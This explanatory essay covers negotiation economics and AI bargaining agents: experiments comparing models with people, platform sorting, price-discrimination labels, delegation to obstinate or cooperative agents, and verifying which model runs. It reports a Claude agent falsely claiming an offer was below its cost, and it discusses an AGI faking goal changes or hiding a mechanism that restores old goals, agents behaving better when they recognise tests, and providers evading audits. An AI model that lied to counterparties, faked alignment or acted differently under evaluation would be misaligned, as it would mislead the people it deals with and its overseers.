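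In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours. All these percentages are measured against the best allocation that a planner who knew every private value could find. Nobody could be expected to reach that allocation in nine proposals with those values hidden, so GPT-4o's 38-point shortfall cannot all be attributed to poor bargaining.

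The Bayesian agents offer a fairer comparison because they faced the same secrecy and limit on proposals. They secured at least 12 points more than GPT-4o, so at least that much of GPT-4o's loss came from how it played. However, the Bayesian agents assume that an opponent accepts any currently profitable trade, and a cleverer opponent might refuse such trades to hide its values. Their result shows what groups of these agents can achieve together, but some players might still gain by switching to another strategy.

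Groups with similar total gains also bargained differently. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the others a good deal and were usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but the others refused them more often. The Bayesian agents made greedy proposals that the others often rejected, yet they produced the largest total gains, so ranking by the number of accepted offers would have understated their performance.

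The language models in this comparison date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. The 62% is therefore a poor guide to what current models would do. The human result is less likely to go out of date.

### Real goods and real sellers

In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees let Claude agents buy and sell their personal belongings, and no one approved the individual steps. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less than weaker ones.

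A better price only moves gains from one side to the other. Prices from completed deals are not enough to tell whether the agents lost worthwhile trades. That would require the true limits of the owners whose goods did not sell and of the people who might have bought them. Blaming the agents for any shortfall would also require knowing the second best for those limits, which the prices don't provide either.

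People bargaining in markets face the same problem. Bergemann and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which buyers and sellers alternate offers much as the models did in the tournament. Patient buyers paid less, and experienced traders did better. Sellers lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs as talks went on, as expected if each side was gradually testing the other's limit. People also bargained differently over cheap and expensive goods, which Backus and colleagues attribute to the fixed cost of negotiating.

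These records are useful for studying how people haggle, but they measure less directly how much people lose by failing to trade. Suppose a buyer's last offer for a camera is $80, the seller's last price is $100, and the talks end. If the buyer would have paid up to $95 and the seller would have accepted as little as $85, they lost $10 of gains from trade. If the buyer's limit was $80 and the seller's was $85, they were right to stop. The record is the same in both cases. In AI experiments, researchers set the limits, so they can check every failure against them.

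### Which losses better agents could remove

Sales below an agent's own limit are the easiest loss to prevent, since the agent already has the information it needs to refuse. Better agents should also be able to choose better quantities and settle sooner. In the supply-chain game, rational players with the same private information lost about a tenth as much as the language models, including losses from delay.

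Other worthwhile deals fail because the two ranges overlap, and some of these failures are unavoidable even when both agents pursue their principals' interests as well as possible. This informational loss depends on the limits, ranging from about 1% of the gains for the $200 Craigslist item to 16% for the lathe.

Most models in the Craigslist and Amazon tournament closed more deals than this theory allows because they were not fully strategic. Principals have reason to prefer agents that concede less. If both sides use such agents, they will fail to close some deals that today's softer agents would have closed. Better agents could then lose less value through mistakes but more because they conceal their private limits.

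## Sorting traders by revealed valuation

If agents lose trades because they conceal their principals' limits, a platform that roughly knows those limits could save some of those trades. We assume for now that the platform's information is true, and leave aside how anyone could prove a type. Even then, the benefit depends on how the platform groups the traders and who sets the price.

### How much a few classes recover

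In a market where every limit from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely on both sides, the best rules lose 5/32 of the first-best gains. The platform could split each side at $500 and announce whether each trader is in the high or low class.

A quarter of meetings pair a high-class workshop with a low-class owner. These pairs can always gain from trading, and a price of $500 suits both sides. Another quarter pair a low-class workshop with a high-class owner, and these pairs have nothing to gain. In the remaining half, both sides are in the same class, and only these pairs are unsure whether to trade. They face the original problem at half the scale, since each limit lies in a range of $500 instead of $1,000. In a double auction, they trade if the workshop's limit exceeds the owner's by at least $125, compared with $250 for unsorted traders.

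The workshop with a limit of $600 and the owner with a limit of $400, who failed to trade in the unsorted double auction, now trade at $500. If the owner's limit were $510, both would be in the high class and the trade would still fail, but the loss would be only $90.

With *n* equal classes on each side, a pair falls in the same class with probability 1/*n*. Everything in that meeting is 1/*n* as large as before, so its first-best gains average 1/(6*n*) instead of 1/6. Same-class meetings therefore account for 1/*n*² of all first-best gains. The best rules lose 5/32 of this part and none of the rest, so the lost share is

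5/(32*n*²).

The platform loses 15.6% of the gains from trade without sorting, 3.9% with two classes and about 1% with four. The share of worthwhile trades that fail falls more slowly and is 7/(16*n) with n classes. With ten classes, about one in 23 still fails, but these trades are worth so little that the platform loses only 0.16% of the gains. Rough information about valuations is therefore enough to recover most of the loss.

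The calculation assumes that the platform sets the price between classes. If workshops could make final offers instead, some trades between classes would also fail, as in the earlier example of ranges that do not overlap.

Sorting also leaves some traders worse off, even when it raises total gains. With two classes, each side's average gain per meeting rises from about $70 to $80. But a workshop with a limit of $600 gains $50 on average, compared with $61 in the unsorted double auction, because every owner knows from its class that it can pay at least $500. Workshops with limits between $500 and about $688 are all worse off for the same reason.

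Finer classes always help in this example because the platform decides who meets whom, but they may not help if buyers choose where to look. *How to Segment a Search Market* (Mekonnen, 2025) studies buyers who use public classes to decide which sellers to approach. In that setting, total gains are highest either when the classes reveal every seller's type or when there are at most two classes, depending on how one buyer's search affects the others' chances.

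### A label that destroys trades

Most of the information a platform holds about buyers is too imprecise to sort them into classes with exact boundaries. The platform may label customers as likely to pay more because of their past purchases, and some of those labels will be wrong.

Suppose a seller offers a data file that costs her nothing to copy. Of every 100 buyers, 40 value it at $2 and 60 at $1, and she cannot tell them apart. She earns $100 by charging $1 and $80 by charging $2. She therefore charges $1, and everyone buys. Total gains are $140, of which the buyers get $40.

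Now a platform gives her a "premium" label that covers all 40 of the $2 buyers and, by mistake, a third of the $1 buyers. In the premium group, she would earn $80 by charging $2 and $60 by charging $1, so she charges $2, and the 20 mislabelled buyers leave without the file. She still charges $1 to the other 40. Total gains fall from $140 to $120, or from $1.40 to $1.20 per buyer.

The seller's profit nevertheless rises from $100 to $120, so she would pay for a label that reduces the market's total gains. The buyers lose their entire $40 gain. A perfect label would leave total gains unchanged, but the seller would keep all $140 by charging each buyer exactly what the file is worth to him. As in the settlement example when most plaintiffs were strong, no gains were being lost without the label, so a perfect label could only redistribute them.

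A less accurate label can do less harm. If the premium group wrongly included 39 of the $1 buyers, the seller would still charge $2 there, and total gains would fall to $101. If it included 41 of them, she would earn more by charging $1, and total gains would return to $140.

Labels can also enable trades that would otherwise fail. If the proportions are reversed, so that 60 buyers value the file at $2 and 40 at $1, the seller charges $2 and earns $120, and the $1 buyers go without. Suppose a label puts all the $1 buyers in one group with half of the $2 buyers. In that group a price of $1 earns $70 and a price of $2 earns $60, so she charges $1. The other 30 buyers pay $2. Everyone buys, total gains rise from $120 to $160, and both the seller and the buyers as a group are better off.

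The sorting works because the cheaper group contains enough $1 buyers to make a low price worthwhile for the seller, and enough $2 buyers to leave some of the gains with buyers. It can fail if the platform misjudges the market. If 70 of the 100 buyers valued the file at $2, the same rule would put 35 of them in a group with the 30 who valued it at $1. The seller would then charge everybody $2, so the label would have no effect.

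### The range of possible outcomes

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out how such labels can divide the gains from trade when one seller with a known cost sets the price in each group. Three bounds apply. Buyers cannot lose on average, because nobody buys at a price above his value. Total gains cannot exceed the first best. The seller cannot earn less than she would without labels, because she can still charge every group the price that was best for the whole market. Tekdir (2026) gives a short proof of this third bound in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that for every division of gains within these bounds, some set of labels achieves it.

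An example from the 2013 working paper of the same title shows how wide the range is. Suppose 450 buyers value a good at $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5, with 90 at each value, and the seller has no costs. Without labels, she charges $3 and earns $810. The buyers gain $270, and another $270 is lost because the $1 and $2 buyers don't buy. The table compares two ways of labelling these buyers.

| Group | $1 buyers | $2 buyers | $3 buyers | $4 buyers | $5 buyers | Price |
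|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful labels, A | 90 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | $1 |
| Helpful labels, B | 0 | 72 | 48 | 48 | 48 | $2 |
| Helpful labels, C | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | $3 |
| Harmful labels, D | 40 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 0 | $4 |
| Harmful labels, E | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 90 | $5 |

With the helpful labels, everyone buys and total gains reach the first best of $1,350. With the harmful ones, only the $4 and $5 buyers trade, each paying his full value, and total gains fall to $810. The seller earns $810 in both cases, so she has no reason to prefer the helpful labels.

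In each of these groups, the price shown earns her as much as her original price of $3 would. (In group C, the two prices are the same.) Moving a few buyers between groups would make the price shown strictly more profitable for her and worsen the result only slightly. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) describes groupings where the outcome depends on how the seller breaks such ties. They produce the first best if she picks the lowest of her equally profitable prices and the smallest possible total gains if she picks the highest.

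A designer who knows every buyer's value has to build groups like these on purpose. Grouping buyers by ordinary labels, such as region or age, can do harm even if nobody intends it. In 1920 Arthur Pigou studied two groups of buyers with straight-line demand, both of which would buy at a single price. When the seller charged the groups different prices, she sold the same quantity, but some units went to buyers who valued them less than the buyers who dropped out did, so total gains fell. Later economists found other demand curves for which separate prices raise total gains.

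Tekdir points out that platforms and regulators usually set one policy for many markets and rarely know the demand in any of them. If the seller's cost is zero and they know only that values lie between $0 and $1,000, they can still conclude that no market and no set of labels will give buyers more than about $368 each on average. This ceiling is of little use in predicting whether a given label would help, because that depends on the particular mix of buyers.

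### Why a claim cannot replace evidence

The helpful labels put people with the same value in groups that pay different prices. In the data-file example, half of the $2 buyers pay $1 and half pay $2. If the platform asked buyers which group they belonged to, they would all name the $1 group. That group would then contain the whole market, and the seller would go back to charging $2. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris acknowledge in a footnote to the working paper that buyers who know their values would have this reason to misreport them, even to an intermediary that wants to help.

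The two-class market for lathes has the same weakness. A workshop with a limit of $600 makes an average of $50 per meeting if it says it is in the high class, but would make about $113 if it claimed to be in the low class and the owners believed it. It would no longer meet high-class owners, but it could rarely gain from those meetings anyway. Almost every high-class workshop would do better by claiming the low class, except those with limits above about $979, which gain enough from high-class owners to tell the truth. Once the other workshops had joined the low class, owners would stop treating the low-class label as a sign of a low limit.

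Owners are tempted to overstate their costs, and Erdogan and colleagues recorded an AI agent doing so. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it $22.40 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which valued it at $26.60. When the buyer offered $25, the seller noted privately that this would earn it $2.60, but replied that $25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the buyer then assumed that the seller's cost was above $25. It made a last offer of $26, which the seller also refused. Any price between their limits would have given the two a combined gain of $4.20.

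Even incomplete evidence changes the situation. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade*, Mao, Paes Leme and Wang (2021) let the parties send signals, which must be true, before the seller sets a price. In one of their examples, a component costs the seller $0 or $2 with equal probability, and is worth $6 to the buyer with probability one-third and $3 otherwise. Without signals, a seller with a cost of $2 charges $6, so a buyer who values the component at $3 doesn't buy it. The gains from trade average $2.67 out of a possible $3.

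Suppose the supplier agrees beforehand to reveal her cost half the time when it is $0. When she reveals it, she charges $3, as she would have anyway. When she reveals nothing, a buyer with a value of $6 reveals it one-third of the time and pays $6. If neither side reveals anything, the chance that the buyer's value is $6 drops to one-quarter. Then even a supplier with a cost of $2 loses nothing by charging $3, and every trade takes place. The supplier's average gain rises from $2.17 to $2.25, and the buyer's rises from $0.50 to $0.75.

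Mao and colleagues prove that two such messages are enough when the buyer has only two possible values, however many costs the supplier might have. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem assumes that either side can pretend to have a different limit. But the parties have to commit to the pattern before they learn their limits. Otherwise, a $6 buyer whose turn it is to reveal his value would stay silent, because he would gain nothing from the sale.

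### What ten models did with true information

Erdogan and colleagues tested how AI agents behave when a trusted source tells them about the other side. They ran ten models in three kinds of market, usually with copies of the same model on both sides, and instructed each agent to maximize its own gain. At the lowest information level, agents knew only their own values or costs, except in bargaining, where they also knew the range of possible limits. With coarse information, they learned something general about the others, and with full information, they learned the others' exact values. The models ran at a low reasoning setting. The researchers measured variation between markets but not between repeated runs, so small differences mean little.

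In the resource trade, two agents each held a large stock of a good that the other valued more, and had eight messages to arrange a swap. With coarse information, each agent knew which good the other preferred. When agents had full information instead, gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2% to 88.4% for GPT-5.1. They rose from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna and from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

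A greedy offer can reduce total gains even if the other side accepts it. In one market, agents with coarse information exchanged two units of one good for two of the other and reached the maximum total gain. With exact values, the first agent saw that it could get the same two units for only one of its own. This raised its own gain, but total gains fell by a quarter because it kept a unit that the other agent valued more. GPT-6 Sol's agents made many more such offers when they knew exact values. In markets where the second agent had more scope for such offers, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

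The models that benefited from exact values had mostly been missing good swaps before. Good swaps are harder to find with ten kinds of goods than with two, because there are far more possible swaps. With ten kinds, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models and barely changed them for GPT-6 Sol.

**Bargaining over a single good.** Here, coarse information meant a verifier's confirmation that a mutually profitable price existed. The score described earlier combines whether the agents agree with how evenly they split the gains. A platform should keep these separate, as the table does for two models. An agreement scores 1 if the gains are split equally and 0.36 if they are split 90–10.

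| Model and message limit | Information | Agreement rate | Evenness score of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93.3% | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 |

Full information eliminated Grok 4.7's failed trades, so the fall in its combined score from 0.71 to 0.17 came entirely from lopsided deals. A platform that cares about total gains would count this as a success, since any agreed price realises all the gains from trading a single good. A principal who got the smaller share might not, because a score of 0.17 is about what a 96–4 split would earn.

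The side that made the first offer usually took most of the gains. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the buyer's limit took 97.3% of the gains when they made that offer and 0.4% when they received it. With six messages, those shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also split the gains more evenly when they could exchange more messages, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they went first.

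Every bargaining case was designed to allow a profitable trade. Erdogan and colleagues drew costs and values uniformly between $20 and $100, discarded pairs in which the buyer's value did not exceed the seller's cost (about half of all random pairs), and chose 15 of the rest. The results therefore cannot show how much time disclosure would save by ending hopeless talks, or how many bad sales it would prevent. It might prevent some, because Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8.9% of negotiations with the least information, 5.6% with coarse information and none with full information. A safeguard blocked these deals. In one of them, a buyer with a value of $41.40 accepted $55 even though it had reasoned that it should refuse.

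The coarse condition is also the experiment's closest match to a market sorted so well that every pair can gain. Even so, GPT-5.1 failed to close 30% of its deals with four messages, and Grok 4.7 failed to close 20% with six. Telling agents that a good price exists is evidently a poor substitute for naming one, as the platform does when it sets a boundary price between classes.

In the double auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, with no discussion. Coarse information consisted of a ranking of buyers by value and a separate ranking of sellers by cost. Full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. Grok 4.7's gains fell the most, from 97.4% of the maximum to 62.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. With full information, these two models lost more than twice the share of possible gains that is unavoidably lost in the lathe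 market when limits are private, although the markets differ too much for an exact comparison.

The agents still ranked themselves in nearly the right order, so the auction paired the right buyers with the right sellers. But sellers who knew how much buyers could pay asked for more, and buyers who knew the sellers' costs generally offered less. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90, the seller's cost is $40, and both know these figures. Each knows there is $50 to claim, but if the buyer bids $50 and the seller asks for $80, they don't trade. Most of the harm occurred in markets like this, where the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was at least $35. When that gain was between $2 and $8, several models completed more trades with full information.

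Who receives the information can matter as much as how detailed it is. In a further test of resource trade, Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents' values to a mediator, another copy of the same model, and told it to maximize total gains. The mediator proposed a swap, which the two agents could only accept or refuse. The four models tested this way came close to the maximum when the mediator had exact values, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with exact values. The researchers supplied the mediator with true values, but a platform that asked the agents for their values would have to rely on what they claimed.

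The effect of disclosure also depended on which models traded with each other. When Claude Sonnet 5 traded resources with Grok 4.3, disclosing exact values raised total gains by between 10.8 and 23.8 percentage points, depending on the market. When GPT-5.1 traded with Gemini 3.7 Flash, disclosing exact values lowered total gains by 9.6 points in markets where one side had more scope for greedy offers. In the auctions, all six tested combinations of models did worse with exact values.

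## Choosing and matching agents by how they bargain

The agents in those auctions missed good trades because each side demanded more than the other would concede. How hard an agent bargains is part of its behavioural type, which the principal chooses by picking a model and writing its instructions.

### Why a principal might send an unyielding agent

Suppose a workshop would pay up to $1,000 for a lathe, the lathe's owner would accept as little as $900, and both know this. They have $100 of gains to divide, which two flexible agents would split equally. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an unyielding negotiator that refuses any deal that gives it less than 80% of the money. The table shows each side's gain, with the workshop's first.

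| | Owner sends a flexible agent | Owner sends an unyielding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop sends a flexible agent | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| Workshop sends an unyielding agent | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

If the workshop chooses first and the owner can see its choice, the workshop should send the unyielding agent. The owner then does best to send a flexible one and take $20. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal picks an agent that bargains differently than the principal would, to change what the other side does. The unyielding agent would walk away from anything below $80. If the workshop bargained for itself and threatened to do the same, the owner would not believe it, because the workshop would rather have $20 than nothing.

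The owner can reason in the same way. If each side has to choose its agent before seeing the other's choice, both may send unyielding agents and get nothing, as with the incompatible commitments Clifton describes.

The advantage also depends on the other side knowing what kind of agent it faces. Merely announcing that the agent won't accept less than $80 wouldn't be enough, because an agent that would accept less could announce the same thing.

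### Waiting for the other side to give in

In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), neither side knows whether the other is obstinate. An obstinate type always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that much and refuses anything less. Flexible bargainers can copy its opening demand. Once two such demands conflict, showing any flexibility amounts to giving in, so the two sides enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to concede.

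Suppose 5% of agents on each side are obstinate and demand $80 of the $100, flexible agents open with the same demand, and each hour of waiting costs 3% of what an agent stands to gain. A flexible agent that concedes now gets $20, so waiting an hour costs it 60 cents. If the other side concedes first, the agent gets $60 more, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 1% chance of conceding each hour. Under the formulas in Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, flexible agents concede at random times that keep each side's chance of conceding at 1% an hour. After about 300 hours, all the flexible agents have conceded, and any agent still holding out must be obstinate.

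The first concession takes about 50 hours on average, and delay destroys $60 of the $100. A flexible agent can expect to gain only $20, the same as if it had given in at the start. In this symmetrical example, making obstinate agents rarer doesn't help, even if they were one in a million, because flexible agents would hold out for longer.

A more modest demand does help. Suppose the workshop's agent asks for $50, and 5% of agents that ask for $50 would never accept less. Because the owner's agent could have $50 at once, an hour's wait now costs it $1.50, while the workshop's agent still loses 60 cents. The owner's agent has an 83% chance of giving in immediately, and the workshop's expected gain rises from $20 to $45. Abreu and Gul prove that when many obstinate demands are possible, delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. The shares then depend only on patience, and a side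 that is twice as patient gets two-thirds.

People seem to imitate obstinate opponents. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran this game in the laboratory with obstinate types built in, and their subjects copied those types' demands. A tough opening offer is therefore poor evidence that an agent is obstinate.

If a platform could tell the two types apart and announce them, it would save nearly all of the $60. Two flexible agents would split the money at once, and a flexible agent facing an obstinate one would immediately accept $20. Only pairs of obstinate agents would fail to agree, and they make up one meeting in 400 when the platform pairs agents at random.

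The platform could avoid even those failures by pairing every obstinate agent with a flexible one. But obstinate agents would then always earn $80, so principals would have a strong reason to switch to them. If the platform instead pairs agents of the same type, 5% of meetings are between two obstinate agents and all of those fail, so a principal gains nothing by sending an obstinate agent. Pairing by type loses more deals at first but discourages the obstinate bargaining that causes the losses.

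### Hiring a lawyer known to cooperate

Clients in a lawsuit may sort themselves in this way without any platform. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) imagine two litigants who dispute $100 and each hold some information that would hurt their own case. If both disclose it, the judge awards each $50. If both hide it, each spends $15 to extract part of what the other is hiding and ends up with $35. If only one hides information, that litigant gets $70 and the other gets $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each litigant does better by hiding whatever the other does, so both hide and together waste $30.

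The litigants could sign a contract to disclose everything, but a judge would have trouble telling whether either had kept it. A reputation for openness would help, but most litigants never meet again. Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, observe that very few pairs of litigants face each other often, while lawyers do and share information about one another.

Gilson and Mnookin therefore have each client choose a lawyer before the case begins. Some lawyers have a reputation for disclosing everything, and others, whom they call gladiators, for fighting over every document. A client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer and sees that the other side has chosen a gladiator can switch lawyers at no cost, but after that nobody can switch. The only remaining outcomes are $50 each if both lawyers are cooperative and $35 each if both are gladiators. A client who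 starts with a cooperative lawyer therefore loses nothing, and gains $15 if the other client does the same.

This works because a client who faces a gladiator is willing to hire one too, which raises the client's return from $15 to $35. When the owner and the workshop divide the lathe's $100, the same response would cut the workshop's return from $20 to nothing. The owner knows that the workshop won't respond this way, so the owner can safely send an unyielding agent. Agents with a reputation for cooperation can thus reduce the cost of a dispute, but they offer much less protection against an opponent who insists on a larger share.

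They also don't help when one side profits from the dispute itself. Gilson and Mnookin cite New York commercial cases from the 1970s, in which a defendant who lost owed at most 6% annual interest for the period before judgment. Market rates between 1974 and 1980 ranged from 10.5% to 21.5%, so a debtor could earn the difference for as long as the case lasted and had a strong reason to hire a gladiator.

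Some lawyers appear to sort themselves where both sides would gain from cooperation. Mnookin discussed the question with 20 family lawyers in California, and the researchers interviewed five members of an elite association of divorce lawyers in depth. These lawyers agreed on which of their colleagues were cooperative and which were "gladiators". Cooperative lawyers exchanged documents informally when they faced each other, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. One lawyer said that a case against a certain well-known gladiator meant "you're going to court and it's going to be big bucks". The interviews can't show how much of any saving was due to the lawyers, because couples who wanted a peaceful divorce tended to choose peaceful lawyers.

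### An experiment with fixed agents

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the theory on 86 Harvard law students, who kept the money they earned. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and a third followed any mixture of moves the student specified. Over the ten rounds, two cooperative agents earned $5 each and two uncooperative ones earned $3 each. When an uncooperative agent met a cooperative one, the uncooperative agent earned $7 and the cooperative one earned $1.

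In the first group, 40 students chose an agent and could not change it. In the second, 46 students chose under the Gilson–Mnookin rules, so anyone who had picked the cooperative agent and faced a different one could change. The cooperative agent was chosen by 17.5% of the first group and 76.1% of the second. Cooperative moves made up 39.0% of all moves in the first group and 80.4% in the second.

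The 80.4% figure is based on the moves that students first chose. Nine of the 35 students who had picked the cooperative agent found that they faced a different agent, and all nine switched away from the cooperative one. Cooperation was about 64% in the moves that the agents finally played. Students earned an average of $4.28, compared with $3.78 in the first group. Full cooperation would have earned each student $5, so the new rules cut the average shortfall from $1.22 to $0.72.

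The students' agents could not break their word, and nobody could replace them partway through. Croson and Mnookin point out that they tested what clients do when the theory's conditions hold, not whether real lawyers meet those conditions. An AI agent whose instructions nobody can change would resemble these agents more closely than a lawyer does.

### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

The first condition is that each side can see whom the other has chosen before the dispute begins. In litigation, the plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint, and a defendant needs a lawyer even to ask for more time. A lawyer's name is informative because it indicates how that lawyer bargains. An AI model's name is less informative. Different models do bargain differently, but so can two copies of one model with different instructions, which the other side usually cannot read. A workshop could truthfully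 announce that it uses a model with a cooperative record, even though it has told that model to accept no less than $80 of the gains.

Switching agents should be easy before the dispute and hard once it is under way. A client who fires a lawyer mid-case has to pay another to learn the case, and this cost grows as the case goes on. But the principal of an AI agent can rewrite its instructions at any time for free, and a replacement can read the whole file in seconds. In the lawsuit over $100, a litigant could name a cooperative agent and then, just before the exchange of documents, tell it to hide the damaging ones. This would earn the litigant $70 instead of $50 if the other side disclosed everything. But an opponent who expects the trick will hide documents too, leaving each with $35.

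A platform could prevent this by freezing both agents' instructions when the dispute begins, or by telling each side when the other's instructions change. It could also take a deposit. Hiding the documents gains a litigant $20, so the risk of losing a $25 deposit would deter it if the platform could detect the breach.

The agent's reputation for cooperating must also be worth more to it than one client would pay it to betray the other side. In the same lawsuit, cooperation saves each client $15, so a cooperative lawyer might charge $5 extra per case. A client would pay up to $20 for a betrayal. A lawyer who expected five more such cases would refuse, because accepting the payment would mean losing $25 in extra fees. An AI agent has no such future income to lose if its principal can relaunch it under a new name.

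The company that provides the agent has a reputation to protect. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a large law firm can resist pressure from a client better than a lawyer working alone, because no single client matters much to it. An AI provider with millions of customers should find this even easier. But Gilson and Mnookin also warn that lawyers who bill by the hour can gain when both sides prolong a case. A provider that charges both sides for computing time would have a similar incentive. Many customers may also prefer whichever provider's agents get them the best prices.

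Finally, the other side has to notice when an agent acts against its reputation, and tell others. The opposing lawyer needs to recognise the breach but doesn't have to be able to prove it in court. Breaches are easier to notice and report when the same few people keep meeting. Gilson and Mnookin cite Wayne Brazil's interviews with Chicago lawyers, which found less evasion and harassment among specialists who regularly faced one another. AI agents may deal with thousands of strangers once each, but a platform could make up for this by keeping records of every negotiation.

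Such records would be hard to interpret when limits are private. If a workshop's agent refuses to go above $750, it may be an unyielding agent whose principal would pay $1,000, or a flexible one whose principal can pay no more. A platform that judged agents by how often they refuse would penalise principals with low limits. The platform could avoid this by testing agents on invented cases with known limits, though an agent that recognised the test might behave better than it would in a real negotiation.

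Principals might instead tell their agents to cooperate until the other side stops. Most lawyers describe themselves this way, according to Gilson and Mnookin. The same strategy, tit for tat, won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but the programs in that tournament always had accurate information about their opponents' moves. In a later tournament where programs could misread moves, tit for tat came eighth out of 13 because a single misreading set off a chain of retaliation, and a more forgiving strategy won. Such misreadings would be common in a negotiation with private limits, where an honest refusal can look like a hostile one.

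The language-model experiments described earlier don't show whether sorting agents by behaviour would prevent failed trades, because researchers paired agents by model, often with copies of themselves, rather than by how readily they had conceded in the past. Using the same model on both sides didn't guarantee agreement. A direct test would measure how readily each agent concedes in one set of cases, pair agents by that measure in another set, and compare the failures and delays with those of random pairs.

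### Agents that change their own goals

A sufficiently advanced system might choose its own way of bargaining. Miller and colleagues consider an AGI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would normally protect this goal, because a system with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. But if other agents can see at least part of its goal and respond to it, changing the goal may produce more paperclips. If the system came to detest any deal that gave it less than 80%, and others could see this, they would probably offer it 80%. But two such systems would get nothing from each other, like the two unyielding agents in the table.

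The change could also make a system more cooperative. A system that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks might both adopt a goal that values the two objects equally, so that neither system has a reason to betray the other. Miller and colleagues offer no experiments, and they say nobody can predict how an AGI would alter itself to negotiate, because that depends on which negotiations it expects.

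Reputation is also a weaker safeguard when agents can change their goals. A system that breaks a promise can alter itself again to regain trust, so it has less to lose. It would serve its original goal even better by faking the change, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores the old goal. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to anticipate this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. A principal who can secretly rewrite an agent's instructions gives the other side the same reason for distrust, even if the agent cannot change itself.

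## Whether an agent's type can be verified

Suppose the workshop's agent says that it runs on a well-known model, that its instructions are to bargain cooperatively, that it can draft a valid contract of sale, and that the workshop will pay no more than $700. The owner may want proof of each claim, and each requires different evidence. The first three claims are about the agent, but sorting by valuation depends on the last, which is about the workshop.

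Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects AI agents to negotiate for their principals and to verify claims for them with little effort. This is a reasonable hope for facts about agents, but their price limits are much harder to verify.

### Which model is running

Customers who use a model over the internet usually see only the text it returns, so a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways a provider might avoid detection, such as running a compressed version of the advertised model, switching models at random, or using the real one only for questions that look like tests.

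*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for such switches using only the text of the answers. An auditor sends 200 prompts, then runs the advertised model on its own machine to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these make all the answers more or less surprising together. The auditor corrects for this common shift and counts the answers that are still far too surprising.

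The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the model's previous release, and it detected this only 7% of the time when a quarter did.

This is more useful to a principal checking what it is paying for than to the other side of a negotiation. The auditor needs the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which many developers keep secret. The auditor also needs the prompt behind each answer, and a negotiating agent's prompt contains its private instructions.

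A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. It lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data they used. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, and then proves that those weights produced a given answer. *NanoZK* (2026) does this with a separate proof for each layer of the model, and the client checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. The workshop could prove which model wrote an offer without revealing the prompt, but the owner would learn nothing about the instructions in it.

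The main obstacle is the time that proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion weights. With another system and a model about twice that size, commitments would take 23 days, and proving a 2,000-token answer would then take about 18 more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The client can check these in about 12 milliseconds. Because the client sees only part of the computation, this method gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

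### What instructions the agent follows

Secure hardware can prove which program is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that protects a program from outside interference. When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code, which changes if anyone alters a single line. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this fingerprint and a fingerprint of the program's output. Anyone with the published source code can compute the code's fingerprint independently and compare it with the one in the attestation.

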